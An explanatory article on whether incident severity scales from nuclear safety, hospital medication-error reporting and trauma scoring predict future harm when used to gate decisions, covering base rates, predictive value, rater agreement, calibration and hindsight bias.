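# Do severity scales made for past incidents predict harm when used to gate decisions?

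## Severity scales, gates and what it means to predict harm

A severity scale is an ordered set of levels for rating how bad an event or its consequences were. Hospitals grade incidents that injure patients, nuclear authorities grade reactor accidents, and cancer researchers grade the side effects of drugs. Organisations can use the grades to sort past events, count the worst ones and explain them to outsiders.

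A gate is a rule that allows, blocks or escalates something according to a score or level. For example, a software company might hold back a release until engineers have fixed every fault above a certain level. An existing severity scale is a convenient basis for a gate because staff already know the levels and the records go back years. However, people who grade incident reports give retrospective ratings, made after the outcome is known, while a gate requires a prospective rating, based only on what the person operating it knows at the time of the decision. The same level may therefore carry quite different information in the two uses.

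### One industry, two scales

The nuclear industry keeps rating past events separate from gating decisions. In 1990 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency developed INES, a seven-level scale for telling the public how significant a nuclear event was. Each level is about ten times as severe as the one below. The IAEA's *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)* warns against using the levels to trigger emergency response or to compare the safety of plants or countries. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does not require plants to use INES to classify events or send notifications, according to the NRC's *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale*.

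American nuclear plants have a different set of levels for emergencies. The NRC's *Emergency Classification* lists four: Notification of Unusual Event, Alert, Site Area Emergency and General Emergency. One ground for declaring a General Emergency is that events have caused, or will shortly cause, substantial damage to the reactor core, with the potential for an uncontrolled release of radioactive material. The declaration sets off predetermined measures to protect the public, without waiting to see how many people the release harms. INES also covers events in which safeguards failed but nobody was hurt, as well as those that caused damage. Even when levels are designed for decisions, the predictions behind them may be wrong, so someone still has to compare those predictions with what happened.

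*Validity*, the first chapter of the 2014 edition of the American Educational Research Association's *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, treats describing someone's present level and predicting a future outcome as separate interpretations of a score. Each needs its own validation. For example, evidence that a mathematics test places students in the right course is not evidence that it can evaluate their teachers. The chapter also makes anyone who uses scores in a way the test's developer did not support responsible for validating that use. By that standard, an organisation that turns an incident scale into a gate must show that the gate works, and cannot rely on the scale's good record in reporting as evidence.

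### Expected harm

Safety engineers and lawyers give the word "risk" two parts. The EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, defines it as how probable a harm is, combined with how severe that harm would be. Electropedia's *risk* (2013), an entry in an international technical vocabulary, has almost the same wording. The simplest way to combine the parts is to multiply them:

$$\text{expected harm} = \text{probability of harm} \times \text{severity of harm}$$

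If an action could lead to any of several levels of harm, its expected harm is the sum of each level's probability multiplied by its severity. A severity scale gives only the severities. That is enough for a past event, because the harm has already happened, but calculating the expected harm of a future event also requires the probabilities.

Each level on INES is about ten times as severe as the one below it. A level 5 event is therefore about 1,000 times as severe as a level 2 event, and a 1-in-1,000 chance of level 5 carries the same expected harm as a certain level 2. A gate that blocks whatever could reach level 5 and passes whatever stops at level 2 would block the first and pass the second. Because it ignores probability, it would also block a 1-in-10-million chance of level 5 just as it would a 1-in-10 chance.

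Many severity scales have no fixed ratio between levels, so their scores need work before anyone can multiply them by a probability. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks on a five-level harm scale based on earlier frameworks for classifying AI harm. For physical harm, "substantial" means 1 to 99 casualties, while the next level, "severe", runs up to a million deaths. One step on the scale can therefore represent a difference of several thousandfold. The scale contained no probabilities, so the researchers also asked the experts for probabilities covering the five years to late 2030. Two risks, dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics among developers, had the same mean severity, 3.49 out of 5. The experts' average probability of a catastrophic outcome was 21.5% for the first and 16.6% for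 the second. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the gap may not be real, but the mean severities could not have shown such a gap. Saeri and colleagues describe the percentages as summaries of expert belief, not calibrated frequencies, so although they supply the probability that the severity scale lacks, they still have to be checked.

A common remedy is to rate how bad an event could credibly have been (its potential severity) instead of how bad it was. This matters most for a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) gives the example of a vulnerability in a platform for AI agents, which rates 2 to 3 for the harm it caused and 4 to 5 for the harm it could have caused if someone had exploited it. The higher rating is more useful for deciding what to fix, but it still measures only severity, so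 the chance that someone would have exploited the flaw has to be estimated separately.

### How much harm a decision can avert

Even a correct estimate of expected harm is not enough to decide whether to block an action. The benefit of blocking it is the expected harm if the action goes ahead minus the expected harm if it does not. For example, if a patient will die whatever the doctors do, an alarm that correctly predicts the death does not help them prevent it.

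The error can also run the other way. Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024), in *The risks of risk assessment*, retell the case of a model that estimated the risk of death among hospital patients with pneumonia, so that low-risk patients could be treated at home. The model gave patients with asthma a low risk. In the hospital's records they did tend to survive, but only because doctors had often given them intensive care. A gate that sent them home based on their low scores would have removed that care, so the model's predictions would no longer have held under the new policy.

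Sharma and Wilder (2024), in *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, used five randomised trials to examine whether people at highest risk also gain most from intervention. The trials tested cash grants to poor households in India, job training, small school classes, acupuncture for headache and a licorice solution for sore throats after surgery. In most of them, people at higher risk benefited more on average, but benefit varied a great deal among people with similar risk. Choosing recipients by expected benefit beat choosing them by risk when the estimates of benefit were accurate. Most of the trials had too little data to produce such accurate estimates, so Sharma and Wilder had to give the model part of the outcomes in advance. These trials hand out help and do not block anything, so they bear on gates only by analogy. They suggest that risk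 is a passable substitute for avertable harm, which is a better basis for decisions but hard to estimate.

### Why most stopped cases can be harmless

Suppose a gate does use a score that has something to do with future harm. Four quantities describe how it performs:

- The *base rate* is the share of all cases, harmful and harmless, that lead to harm.
- *Sensitivity* is the share of harmful cases that the gate catches. The rest are false negatives.
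- The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless cases that the gate stops.
- *Positive predictive value* is the share of stopped cases that would have been harmful.

Take a base rate of 1 in 1,000, a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%. Both error rates look respectable. Out of 100,000 cases:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 90 | 4,995 | 5,085 |
| Allowed | 10 | 94,905 | 94,915 |
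| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

The gate stops 5,085 cases, and 90 of them would have been harmful. The positive predictive value is 1.8%. As a formula:

$$\frac{0.90 \times 0.001}{0.90 \times 0.001 + 0.05 \times 0.999} \approx 0.018$$

The probability of a high rating given harm is 90%, but the probability of harm given a high rating is under 2%. People easily confuse the two, especially when they work from incident records, which cover only the left-hand column of the table. An analyst can learn from these records that 90 of 100 disasters had a high score beforehand, but not that 4,995 harmless cases had the same high score, because nobody filed reports on those. Rating the 100 disasters more carefully would not recover the missing cases.

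Raising the sensitivity to 100% barely helps, as the positive predictive value is still just under 2%. At a given base rate, that value depends on the likelihood ratio, which is sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate and is 18 here. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) shows that for half the stopped cases to be harmful, the ratio must be at least (1 − base rate) / base rate, which is 999 at a base rate of 1 in 1,000. The paper is about the tools that American courts use to predict violence by defendants awaiting trial. One of them, COMPAS, had a ratio of 4.3 in data on 4,743 defendants from Broward County, Florida. About 17% of the defendants violently reoffended, and 47% of the "high risk" labels were correct. At a base rate of 3%, which is more typical of violent re-arrest before trial, the same ratio would make 12% of the labels correct. One objection is that courts detain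 the most dangerous people, so the true base rate is higher than the rate among those released. Pollanen replies that doubling the base rate to 6% still leaves a required ratio of about 16, while current tools reach 2 to 6.

Predictions can also fail for reasons other than rarity. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites an outside evaluation of a widely used hospital alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The alarm missed 67% of patients with sepsis and flagged 18% of all patients. A flagged patient was therefore less than twice as likely to have sepsis as the average patient (33% caught divided by 18% flagged), whatever the base rate.

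A low positive predictive value can be acceptable, depending on the harm and on what a stop involves. The gate in the table makes about 55 needless stops for each useful one, which is reasonable if a stop takes a minute and the harm is a death, but not if a stop means jail. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from surgery for ovarian tumours. Doctors often recommend the more extensive operation once the probability of cancer reaches 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary operations for each necessary one. That threshold comes from a judgement about how bad an unnecessary operation is compared with a missed cancer. A measure called net benefit takes this kind of judgement into account when evaluating a gate.

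### Reliability, discrimination and calibration

Someone who calls a scale "validated" may mean any of several things. Often the evidence concerns reliability, the degree to which different raters give the same case the same level. The usual statistic is kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would give, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. *Convergence of patient- and physician-reported outcomes in the French National Registry*, which compares patients' and doctors' reports of a muscle disease, gives the formula:

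$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. If two reviewers each call 20 of 100 incidents serious and agree on 84 of the 100, they would be expected to agree on 68 by chance, so kappa is 0.5. If each calls only 2 incidents serious and they agree on 98, kappa is still about 0.5, because they would be expected to agree on about 96 by chance. Weighted kappa, which is used for scales with several levels, penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

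A scale can be reliable and still predict nothing. Two reviewers who read a file that ends with the patient's death will both choose the top level. If the file stops an hour before the death, they may both choose "minor". Kappa is perfect in both cases, but in the second both reviewers are wrong. Poor agreement does limit prediction, because a level that depends on who is on shift cannot track harm closely, but good agreement only removes that limit.

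Discrimination is how well a score ranks harmful cases above harmless ones. A common measure is AUC, the share of all possible pairs of one harmful and one harmless case in which the harmful case has the higher score. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Pollanen argues that AUC misleads, since an AUC of 0.70 can go with a positive predictive value of about 70% when half of all cases are harmful and about 10% when 3% are. Van Calster and colleagues (2024) reject the word "misleading" because AUC properly measures ranking, but their practical advice is much the same, since they hold that no AUC value shows a model to be useful.

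Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. Among cases given a 10% chance of harm, about 10 in 100 should turn out harmful. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two models of heart-disease risk that rank patients almost equally well, with AUCs of 0.771 and 0.776. At a threshold of 20% risk, the well-calibrated model selects 110 of every 1,000 men for treatment, while the other overestimates risk and selects 206. Rescaling the scores can correct an error like that, but it doesn't change the order of the cases, so it cannot help a gate whose score ranks them badly. A severity level such as "level 3" is not a probability, so it has no calibration until someone counts how often harm follows each level.

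Knowing the outcome of an incident can change how a rater scores its severity. Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome as more foreseeable after learning it. Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision or act by its result instead of by what was known at the time. Psychologists have produced both in experiments. A scale can therefore seem more accurate in a review of past incidents than it will be at a gate, where the rater does not yet know the outcome.

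Four questions get at whether a particular scale can bear the weight of a particular gate:

1. What did its makers design it for?
2. What does it now allow, block or escalate?
3. What does the rater know at the moment of rating?
4. Has anyone compared its predictions with outcomes, including the outcomes of cases that came to nothing?

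## Hospital incident ratings and the effect of knowing the outcome

Hospitals grade incidents mainly by what happened to the patient. The best-known scale for medication errors comes from the National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention, an American body known as NCC MERP. The current index from NCC MERP (2022) has nine categories:

| Category | What happened |
|---|---|
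| A | Circumstances could have caused an error |
| B | An error did not reach the patient |
| C | An error reached the patient but did no harm |
| D | Staff had to monitor or treat the patient to make sure of that |
| E | Temporary harm that needed treatment |
| F | Temporary harm that led to a hospital stay or a longer one |
| G | Permanent harm |
| H | Staff had to act to keep the patient alive |
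| I | The error may have contributed to the patient's death |

NCC MERP adopted the index to classify errors by the severity of their outcome, so that hospitals could track them consistently.

The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) has a shorter scale for incidents of all kinds: no harm, mild harm, moderate harm, severe harm and death. The Oregon Patient Safety Commission's *What was the extent of harm to the patient?*, part of a state reporting form with similar levels, defines severe harm as an injury that significantly interferes with the patient's functioning or quality of life, and moderate harm as one that interferes less. Another version of the form defines mild harm as minimal symptoms, or an injury that leads only to extra treatment, monitoring or a longer stay. Staff answer according to how impaired they expect the patient to be, so even this retrospective rating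 involves a small amount of prediction.

The US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals, developed a matrix that also accounts for frequency and potential harm. According to the Betsy Lehman Center's *Safety assessment code matrix*, staff choose one of four severity levels, from minor to catastrophic, and one of four frequencies, from "remote" (once in 5 to 30 years) to "frequent" (possibly several times a year). Together, these give a score from 1 to 3. Staff rate severity by the patient's actual condition if the event reached the patient, and by a reasonable worst case if it was a near miss.

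### One error on three scales

Suppose a patient's notes record an allergy to penicillin, and a doctor prescribes penicillin anyway. Betsi Cadwaladr University Health Board's *What do we mean by moderate or severe harm?* uses an error of this kind to explain the levels at a Welsh health service. The harm is moderate if the patient recovers after four or more days in hospital, and severe if the reaction causes brain damage. On the three American scales, the error could receive these grades:

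| How it ends | NCC MERP | AHRQ | VA matrix (severity only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pharmacist notices before the patient takes the drug | B | No harm | Catastrophic |
| Rash and wheezing, two extra days in hospital, full recovery | F | Mild | Moderate |
| Severe, permanent brain damage | G | Severe | Catastrophic |
| Death | I | Death | Catastrophic |

The doctor made the same mistake in every row. Someone deciding whether to block the prescription would not know which row applied, so they would have to guess to use the first two scales. NCC MERP has only one category, A, for situations in which nothing has yet gone wrong. Category A has no gradations, so a confusing label on a lethal drug gets the same rating as one on a vitamin pill.

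The matrix does give the near miss a high severity, but it oddly rates the error that the pharmacist caught as catastrophic and the one that put the patient in hospital for two more days as only moderate. The NCC MERP index also has an odd order, with a patient whose heart stopped and who then recovered fully in category H, above a patient with permanent brain damage in category G. Neither order is necessarily wrong for keeping records, but a gate that blocked everything from H upwards would block the recovered patient's case and allow the one with permanent brain damage.

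### How far raters agree

Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2020), in *Differences in the perception of harm assessment among nurses*, asked 287 nurses at two Korean hospitals to grade nine written incidents on seven levels adapted from the NCC MERP index. Overall kappa was 0.21. The nurses agreed most on surgery at the wrong site, which 71% placed at the top level, meant for errors that may have contributed to a death. They agreed much less on a mislabelled specimen, which 38% graded as moderate harm, 23% as severe harm and 36% at the top level. Almost all the nurses had received patient safety training, but only 14% had discussed cases as part of it.

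Lee and colleagues contrast their result with kappas from two earlier studies of the AHRQ scale. They cite 0.45 from *The reliability of AHRQ Common Format Harm Scales* (Williams, Szekendi and colleagues, 2015), which surveyed hospital quality and safety managers, and 0.48 from *Accuracy of harm scores entered into an event reporting system* (Abbasi, Adornetto-Garcia and Johnston, 2015), which tested nurses. The abstract of the Williams paper gives slightly higher figures, 0.51 for the older version of the scale and 0.47 for the newer one, rising to 0.58 among more experienced raters. The Korean nurses had more levels to choose from and different incidents to grade, so their lower agreement does not show that they were worse raters. Even the higher kappas leave a lot of disagreement. In three of the nine incidents in the Williams study, fewer than 60% of managers chose the same level.

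Small teams of researchers working from shared definitions agree more closely. In *Revealing the hidden harms in end-of-life care* (Hope, Bowers and colleagues, 2026), two reviewers who graded harm in English and Welsh incident reports reached a kappa of 0.79. In *Getting the whole story*, two researchers who graded patients' complaints reached a weighted kappa of 0.63.

Busy staff usually file the incident reports, and their ratings can miss harm. Hope and colleagues examined 388 reports about injectable drugs for dying patients, all of which the reporters had marked "no harm". They found that 107 (28%) described harm. Most of it was mild, but in one case a nurse had given 15 mg of an antipsychotic instead of 1.5 mg, and the reviewers concluded that the error had hastened the patient's death. Part of the mismatch comes from definitions, because 43 of the reports described psychological harm,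 which the national definitions did not explicitly include at the time.

High agreement can also hide serious inconsistency. In *The incidence of avoidable healthcare-associated harm in prisons in England* (McFadzean, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), pairs of family doctors reviewed prisoners' medical records to judge whether avoidable harm was present, before any question of how severe it was. They agreed in 92.9% of 3,447 cases, but kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was only 0.12.

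Both figures can be true because avoidable harm was rare. Solving the kappa formula for chance agreement gives:

$$p_e = \frac{0.929 - 0.12}{1 - 0.12} \approx 0.92$$

Two doctors who flagged harm at random, at the same low rates, would therefore have agreed about 92% of the time. If both flagged harm equally often, the figures work out roughly like this for every 1,000 records:

| | Second doctor: harm | Second doctor: no harm |
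|---|---|---|
| First doctor: harm | 7 | 35 |
| First doctor: no harm | 35 | 923 |

Each doctor flags 42 records, but only 7 records are flagged by both, compared with about 2 expected by chance. Almost all their agreement is on records in which neither doctor saw anything wrong. A gate based on one doctor's flags would stop mostly different cases from a gate based on the other's.

McFadzean and colleagues also compared the doctors' ratings with those of the research team in 335 cases. Agreement was lower, at 69%, but kappa was higher, at 0.37, because chance agreement in these cases was only about 51%. The doctors often saw harm where the team saw poor care that had not hurt anyone.

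### Judging a decision after learning how it ended

Knowing the outcome does not bias a rating of harm, because harm is what the rater is supposed to measure. Problems arise when reviewers use the outcome to make the other kinds of judgement that a gate depends on, such as how likely the harm was or whether the doctor made a reasonable decision.

In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave students an account of a little-known war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with four possible endings. He told one group nothing about which ending was true, and told each of the other groups that a different ending was. He then asked how likely each ending would have seemed from the account alone. Students gave higher probabilities to the ending they had been told was true. He called this the "knew-it-all-along" effect, as *When common cognitive biases impact debriefing conversations* recounts.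 According to *Complexity in simulation-based education*, a review counted more than 800 published articles on hindsight bias, in fields from medical diagnosis to accident investigation.

Learning an outcome can change what people remember expecting without making the outcome seem more foreseeable. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, people rated a situation before and after learning how it ended. Their memory of what they had expected shifted 7.2 points towards the actual outcome, which is hindsight bias, but they rated the outcome 12.6 points less foreseeable than they had beforehand. Reviewers may not always exaggerate how foreseeable an accident was, but their memory of their own forecasts is unreliable. A hospital that wants to know how dangerous a situation looked to staff has to record their estimates before anyone knows the result, rather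 than during the investigation.

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, described choices that doctors, patients or gamblers had made under uncertainty and told participants how each had turned out. Participants knew they had all the relevant information available to the decision maker, but they still rated the thinking as better, and the person as more competent, when the result was good. They did this even though they said, when asked, that outcomes should not count. Telling reviewers to ignore the outcome is therefore unlikely to be enough to prevent this bias.

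Specialists judging their own field show the same bias. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, took 21 cases in which a patient had been injured and wrote a second version of each, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. In 15 of the 21 pairs, the 112 anaesthetists in the study judged the care more harshly when the injury was permanent. Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one cut the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points.

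Suppose a hospital collects every case that reviewers called inappropriate and uses them to write a rule that blocks similar care in future. Reviewers called some of those cases inappropriate because the patient was unlucky, and the collection leaves out equally risky cases with milder outcomes. The rule would look accurate when the hospital tested it against the same reviews, because the reviewers' knowledge of the injury had shaped both the reviews and the rule.

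*Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation* found a smaller but still important shift in a more recent experiment. Sixty-two Dutch supervisors of trainee family doctors scored diagnostic decisions from 1 to 10, where 5 or below meant insufficient. Only the last sentence of each case varied. The same decisions averaged 6.26 after a good outcome and 5.25, just above the insufficient range, after a bad one.

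Lea, Budworth and colleagues (2025), in *Investigators are human too*, tested the judgements people make after a hospital incident. They recruited 212 people through Twitter: 100 members of the public, 71 healthcare staff and 41 people with expertise in patient safety. Each participant read about three incidents, involving a fall, an X-ray and a wrong dose, along with investigation findings. One incident ended in little or no harm, one in severe harm and one in death, and the researchers varied which incident had which outcome.

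| Average rating, from 1 to 5 | No or low harm | Severe harm | Death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility of staff | 2.99 | 3.16 | 3.25 |
| How avoidable the incident was | 4.02 | 3.98 | 3.98 |
| Importance of investigating | 4.09 | 4.48 | 4.73 |

The outcome most affected whether people thought an investigation was important, although the events leading up to the harm were identical. It had no visible effect on avoidability, which everyone rated highly. Participants also chose 67 punitive recommendations after a death, compared with 42 when there was little or no harm. Among the 41 experts, the number choosing any punitive recommendation rose from 6 to 10. This sample is too small to show how much expertise protects against the bias, but the result gives no reason to think that experts are immune.

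One objection to these experiments is that short written cases are a poor substitute for real investigations. *Using case vignettes*, a study of emergency care that also found outcome and hindsight bias, argues that short cases may instead understate the problem, because a full medical record gives reviewers more material to search for signs that confirm the bad outcome. Investigating in teams could reduce or worsen the bias, since colleagues may correct each other or reinforce a shared mistake.

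AHRQ tries to limit the problem through its definitions. Its reporting format for diagnostic errors covers missed opportunities to make a diagnosis "based on the information that existed at the time", whether or not the patient was harmed. This is the right standard for a gate, but a reviewer who knows that the patient died may still apply it differently. Lea and colleagues suggest testing a stronger remedy, which is to hide the outcome from investigators at first and reveal it later. Hospitals could do this when judging the quality of care, but not when grading harm.

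### England's move away from harm thresholds

A harm rating becomes a gate when hospitals use it to decide which incidents to investigate. NHS England, which runs England's health service, made this national policy in its 2015 Serious Incident Framework, which required hospitals to investigate incidents that met a definition of "serious". That definition depended largely on whether a patient had died or suffered severe harm. The 2022 Patient Safety Incident Response Framework removed the category and its threshold. Hospitals now choose which incidents to investigate based on what they expect to learn, although they must still investigate some, such as deaths probably caused by problems in care.

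Lea and colleagues describe the aim as a more proportionate response that relies less on subjective thresholds and definitions of harm. The evidence on rater agreement supports the complaint about subjectivity. If two nurses can read the same report and choose different levels, the decision to investigate may depend on who filled in the form. Lea and colleagues' experiment supports the concern about proportion. The three endings differed only by chance, so an investigator could have learned as much from the harmless version as from the fatal one.

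That does not show that the new framework works. Lea and colleagues doubt that a policy change alone can overcome people's tendency to treat the worst outcomes as the most important to investigate. A hospital free to choose which incidents to investigate might still choose nearly the same ones as before.

It would also be hard to evaluate the change from national counts of harm. Hope and colleagues note that a new database replaced England's old reporting database in 2023, soon after the new framework appeared. A rise or fall in reported harm around that time could come from the new framework, the new database or a real change in safety. It would be more useful to compare which incidents hospitals investigated before and after the change, and whether the resulting improvements prevented similar events.

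### Reported harm and hospital mortality

If harm ratings help predict future danger, hospitals that report more serious harm might be expected to have worse outcomes. Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015), in *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*, looked for this link in English data. The national database held 5.88 million reports from 148 hospital trusts, covering 2003 to 2013. Staff had rated 70.3% of the incidents as harmless and 0.9% as causing severe harm or death.

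For 2011, Howell and colleagues compared each trust's reports with its mortality index, the number of deaths during or shortly after a hospital stay divided by the number expected for its mix of patients. The correlation between mortality and the overall reporting rate was −0.01. The correlation with the rate of reported deaths was 0.16, which accounts for less than 3% of the variation in trusts' rankings. The rate of reported harm had no detectable relationship with mortality once the researchers adjusted for other features of the trusts.

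Reporting rates were more closely, though still modestly, correlated with how hospitals treated their staff. Rates were higher at trusts where staff felt encouraged to report incidents (a correlation of 0.26) and lower where staff said the trust punished people involved (−0.18). A high rate may therefore mean that a hospital is dangerous, that its staff are candid, or both. Howell and colleagues concluded that regulators should not use reporting rates to judge a hospital's safety.

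However, this result is not strong evidence that individual harm ratings are useless. Howell and colleagues cite an earlier review of patient records, which found that the reporting system captured only about 5% of harmful errors. The mortality index is also only weakly related to the share of deaths that were avoidable. And the researchers compared reports and deaths over the same period, so they did not test whether ratings predict later harm. The study does rule out a regulator simply treating the number of serious incidents a hospital reports as a forecast.

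### Triggers based on what could have happened

A hospital can also investigate incidents that could have caused serious harm but did not, as some other industries do. According to the VA National Center for Patient Safety's *Root Cause Analysis*, an incident's score on the VA's matrix can determine whether staff must investigate its underlying causes in a root cause analysis, and near misses may qualify.

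The matrix includes frequency, but not always the frequency of the harm being rated. For a near miss, staff rate the severity of the worst case and how often the near miss occurs, which leaves out the chance that the near miss would have led to the worst case. Suppose staff on a ward catch 100 patients a year as they start to fall, and one in 10,000 of those falls would have been fatal. The event gets the top score because the worst case is death and the near misses are frequent, even though without staff to catch them, these patients would suffer about one fatal fall a century.

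Hong Kong's public hospitals use both actual and potential harm as triggers. *Our first review*, an evaluation of their investigations, covers 214 reported events between October 2016 and September 2018, including 137 medication errors that could have led to death or permanent harm. No medication error in the review had caused death or major permanent loss of function, so a trigger based only on those outcomes would have missed all 137.

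None of the 137 errors had a grave outcome, so the true share that end gravely is probably below about 2%, assuming that hospitals reported errors with and without grave outcomes equally well. Under the broader trigger, most investigations would therefore concern a type of error that rarely causes grave harm. This may still be worthwhile if an investigation requires few resources and leads to a change that protects many patients.

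*Swedish national survey on MR safety compared with CT* (Hansson, Olsrud and colleagues, 2019) scored incidents in scanning departments for both actual and potential severity. Magnetic resonance (MR) scanners contain powerful magnets that can pull metal objects through the air. Of 97 distinct MR incidents that staff described, 79 involved such objects, but only three of those injured anyone. CT scanners, which use X-rays, had more injuries, including a fatal allergic reaction to an injected contrast agent. A ranking by actual harm would have directed attention to CT and away from the danger in MR, where 16% of incidents received the highest score for potential severity.

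Hansson and colleagues describe an earlier accident in which an oxygen tank flew into an MR scanner and killed a six-year-old boy. Two near misses with flying objects had come before it, but staff had not properly shared the information or reviewed their safety procedures. The case shows that a near miss can reveal a real hazard in time to act on it, but not how often near misses lead to deaths. In the Swedish survey, staff described 57 near misses with flying objects in a year and no resulting deaths.

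### The case for keeping harm-based triggers

The most practical argument for harm thresholds is that hospitals cannot investigate everything. English hospitals filed about 1.1 million reports in the last year that Howell and colleagues studied. If 0.9% involved severe harm or death, as in the decade as a whole, a harm threshold would have selected roughly 10,000 for investigation. Any replacement has to reduce the number as sharply, and a rating of potential harm may not, because staff can imagine a death resulting from many ordinary mistakes.

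Investigations also have purposes besides preventing the next incident. Lea and colleagues mention accountability, compensation and repairing relationships. A family whose relative has died may deserve an explanation even if the hospital expects to learn nothing new. For that purpose, the harm itself is the reason to investigate, whether or not it predicts anything.

There is also some reason to doubt that harmless incidents are simply harmful ones with better luck. Safety researchers widely assume that the two share the same causes, and Hope and colleagues start from that view. Yet when they compared the reports that they had reclassified as harmful with those that were truly harmless, they found differences:

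| Feature of the report | Harmful (107) | Harmless (281) |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-hours work contributed | 43% | 22% |
| Problems with the timing of medication | 26% | 8% |
| Overdose | 16% | 5% |
| Lost medication | 0% | 11% |

A hospital that studied only the harmless reports would have spent more time on lost medication and less on patients waiting for drugs at night. The comparison is not conclusive, because it covers one type of care and most of the harm was mild. But it suggests that actual harm can help identify which kinds of incident are dangerous, even though it is a poor guide to how dangerous any single incident was.

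*Aligning Patient Safety Event Reporting* (2026), from the American organisations Joint Commission and National Quality Forum, lists 28 types of serious event for hospitals to identify and report. Nine count whatever the outcome, including surgery on the wrong patient and bringing an unapproved object into the room with an MR scanner. The other nineteen count only if they seriously harmed the patient. Medication errors are among the nineteen, so all 137 potentially grave errors in Hong Kong could have fallen outside the list. Counting an event whatever its outcome makes sense where staff can recognise the danger without waiting for the result, as they can with an object in the scanner room. This is harder with medication errors, which range from trivial to lethal.

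The harm-based part of the list still depends on which scale a hospital uses. The Joint Commission and National Quality Forum provide a table showing which levels of common scales count as serious physical harm. The threshold is category E on the NCC MERP index and moderate harm on the AHRQ scale. The patient who reacted to penicillin and spent two extra days in hospital was in category F on the NCC MERP index but had only mild harm on the AHRQ scale, so the same reaction counts as serious at a hospital using the first scale but not at one using the second. The AHRQ threshold also falls between mild and moderate harm, one of the boundaries that the managers surveyed by Williams and colleagues found hardest to draw.

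## Emergency triage and the Injury Severity Score

Ambulance crews and emergency nurses have to triage patients, or sort them by urgency, before anyone knows how they will fare. Triage is a gate because the rating determines which hospital an injured person goes to or how long a sick person waits. Trauma medicine also has a scale for rating severity afterwards, the Injury Severity Score (ISS), which researchers have often used to judge whether the triage decision was right.

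### How the score works

The ISS dates from 1974 and builds on an older scale that grades each injury from 1 (minor) to 6 (unsurvivable). As *The injury severity score* explains, the scorer sorts the injuries into six body regions: head or neck, face, chest, abdomen, limbs or pelvis, and the body's surface. The scorer then takes the worst grade in each region and adds the squares of the three highest:

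$$\text{ISS} = A^2 + B^2 + C^2$$

Suppose a 50-year-old woman falls down the stairs at home, and hospital staff find these injuries:

| Region | Injury | Grade | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head or neck | Small bleed inside the skull | 4 | 16 |
| Head or neck | Fracture at the base of the skull | 3 | None (same region as the bleed) |
| Chest | Three broken ribs | 3 | 9 |
| Limbs or pelvis | Broken collarbone | 2 | 4 |
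| Face | Small cut | 1 | None (only the fourth-worst region) |

Her ISS is 16 + 9 + 4 = 29. The maximum is 75, for three injuries of grade 5 or any injury of grade 6. According to *Trauma scoring systems for evaluating trauma center triage criteria in older adults*, the American College of Surgeons treats a score of 16 or more as a severe injury that needs treatment at a trauma centre. Other sources use "above 15", which is equivalent because scores are whole numbers.

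The arithmetic has some odd results. Two grade 3 leg fractures score 9, but a grade 3 leg fracture and a grade 3 chest injury score 18, which crosses the threshold. The grades also measure more than threat to life. *Same Abbreviated Injury Scale Values May Be Associated with Different Risks* lists permanent impairment and length of treatment among the other things they reflect.

Nobody can calculate the Injury Severity Score at the roadside. *Development and validation of a novel prediction model to identify patients* describes research in which trained registrars code the injuries within 30 days of the patient's arrival. The reasoning is that a bone found broken in hospital was already broken at the scene. That is true, but the ambulance crew did not have the scan that showed the break.

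### Marking a roadside decision with a later score

Field triage means deciding at the scene which hospital a patient needs. *Triage Accuracy and the 2015 Field Trauma Triage Criteria Update* (Tillmann, Nathens and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which severely injured patients were 30% less likely to die within 48 hours if they went straight to a trauma centre. Most injured people do not need a trauma centre, so crews use written criteria to decide who should go to one. In Ontario, the criteria introduced in 2015 include a score below 14 on a 15-point scale of consciousness, systolic blood pressure below 90, certain visible injuries and a fall of at least six metres.

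Suppose the woman who fell downstairs is slightly confused, scores 14 for consciousness, and has normal blood pressure and breathing. She meets none of these criteria, so the crew correctly takes her to the nearest hospital. A registrar later gives her an ISS of 29, and a validation study counts the crew's decision as a mistake.

This kind of mistake is called under-triage. The under-triage rate is normally the share of severely injured patients whom the gate fails to select (1 minus sensitivity). Over-triage usually means the share of selected patients who are not severely injured (1 minus the positive predictive value).

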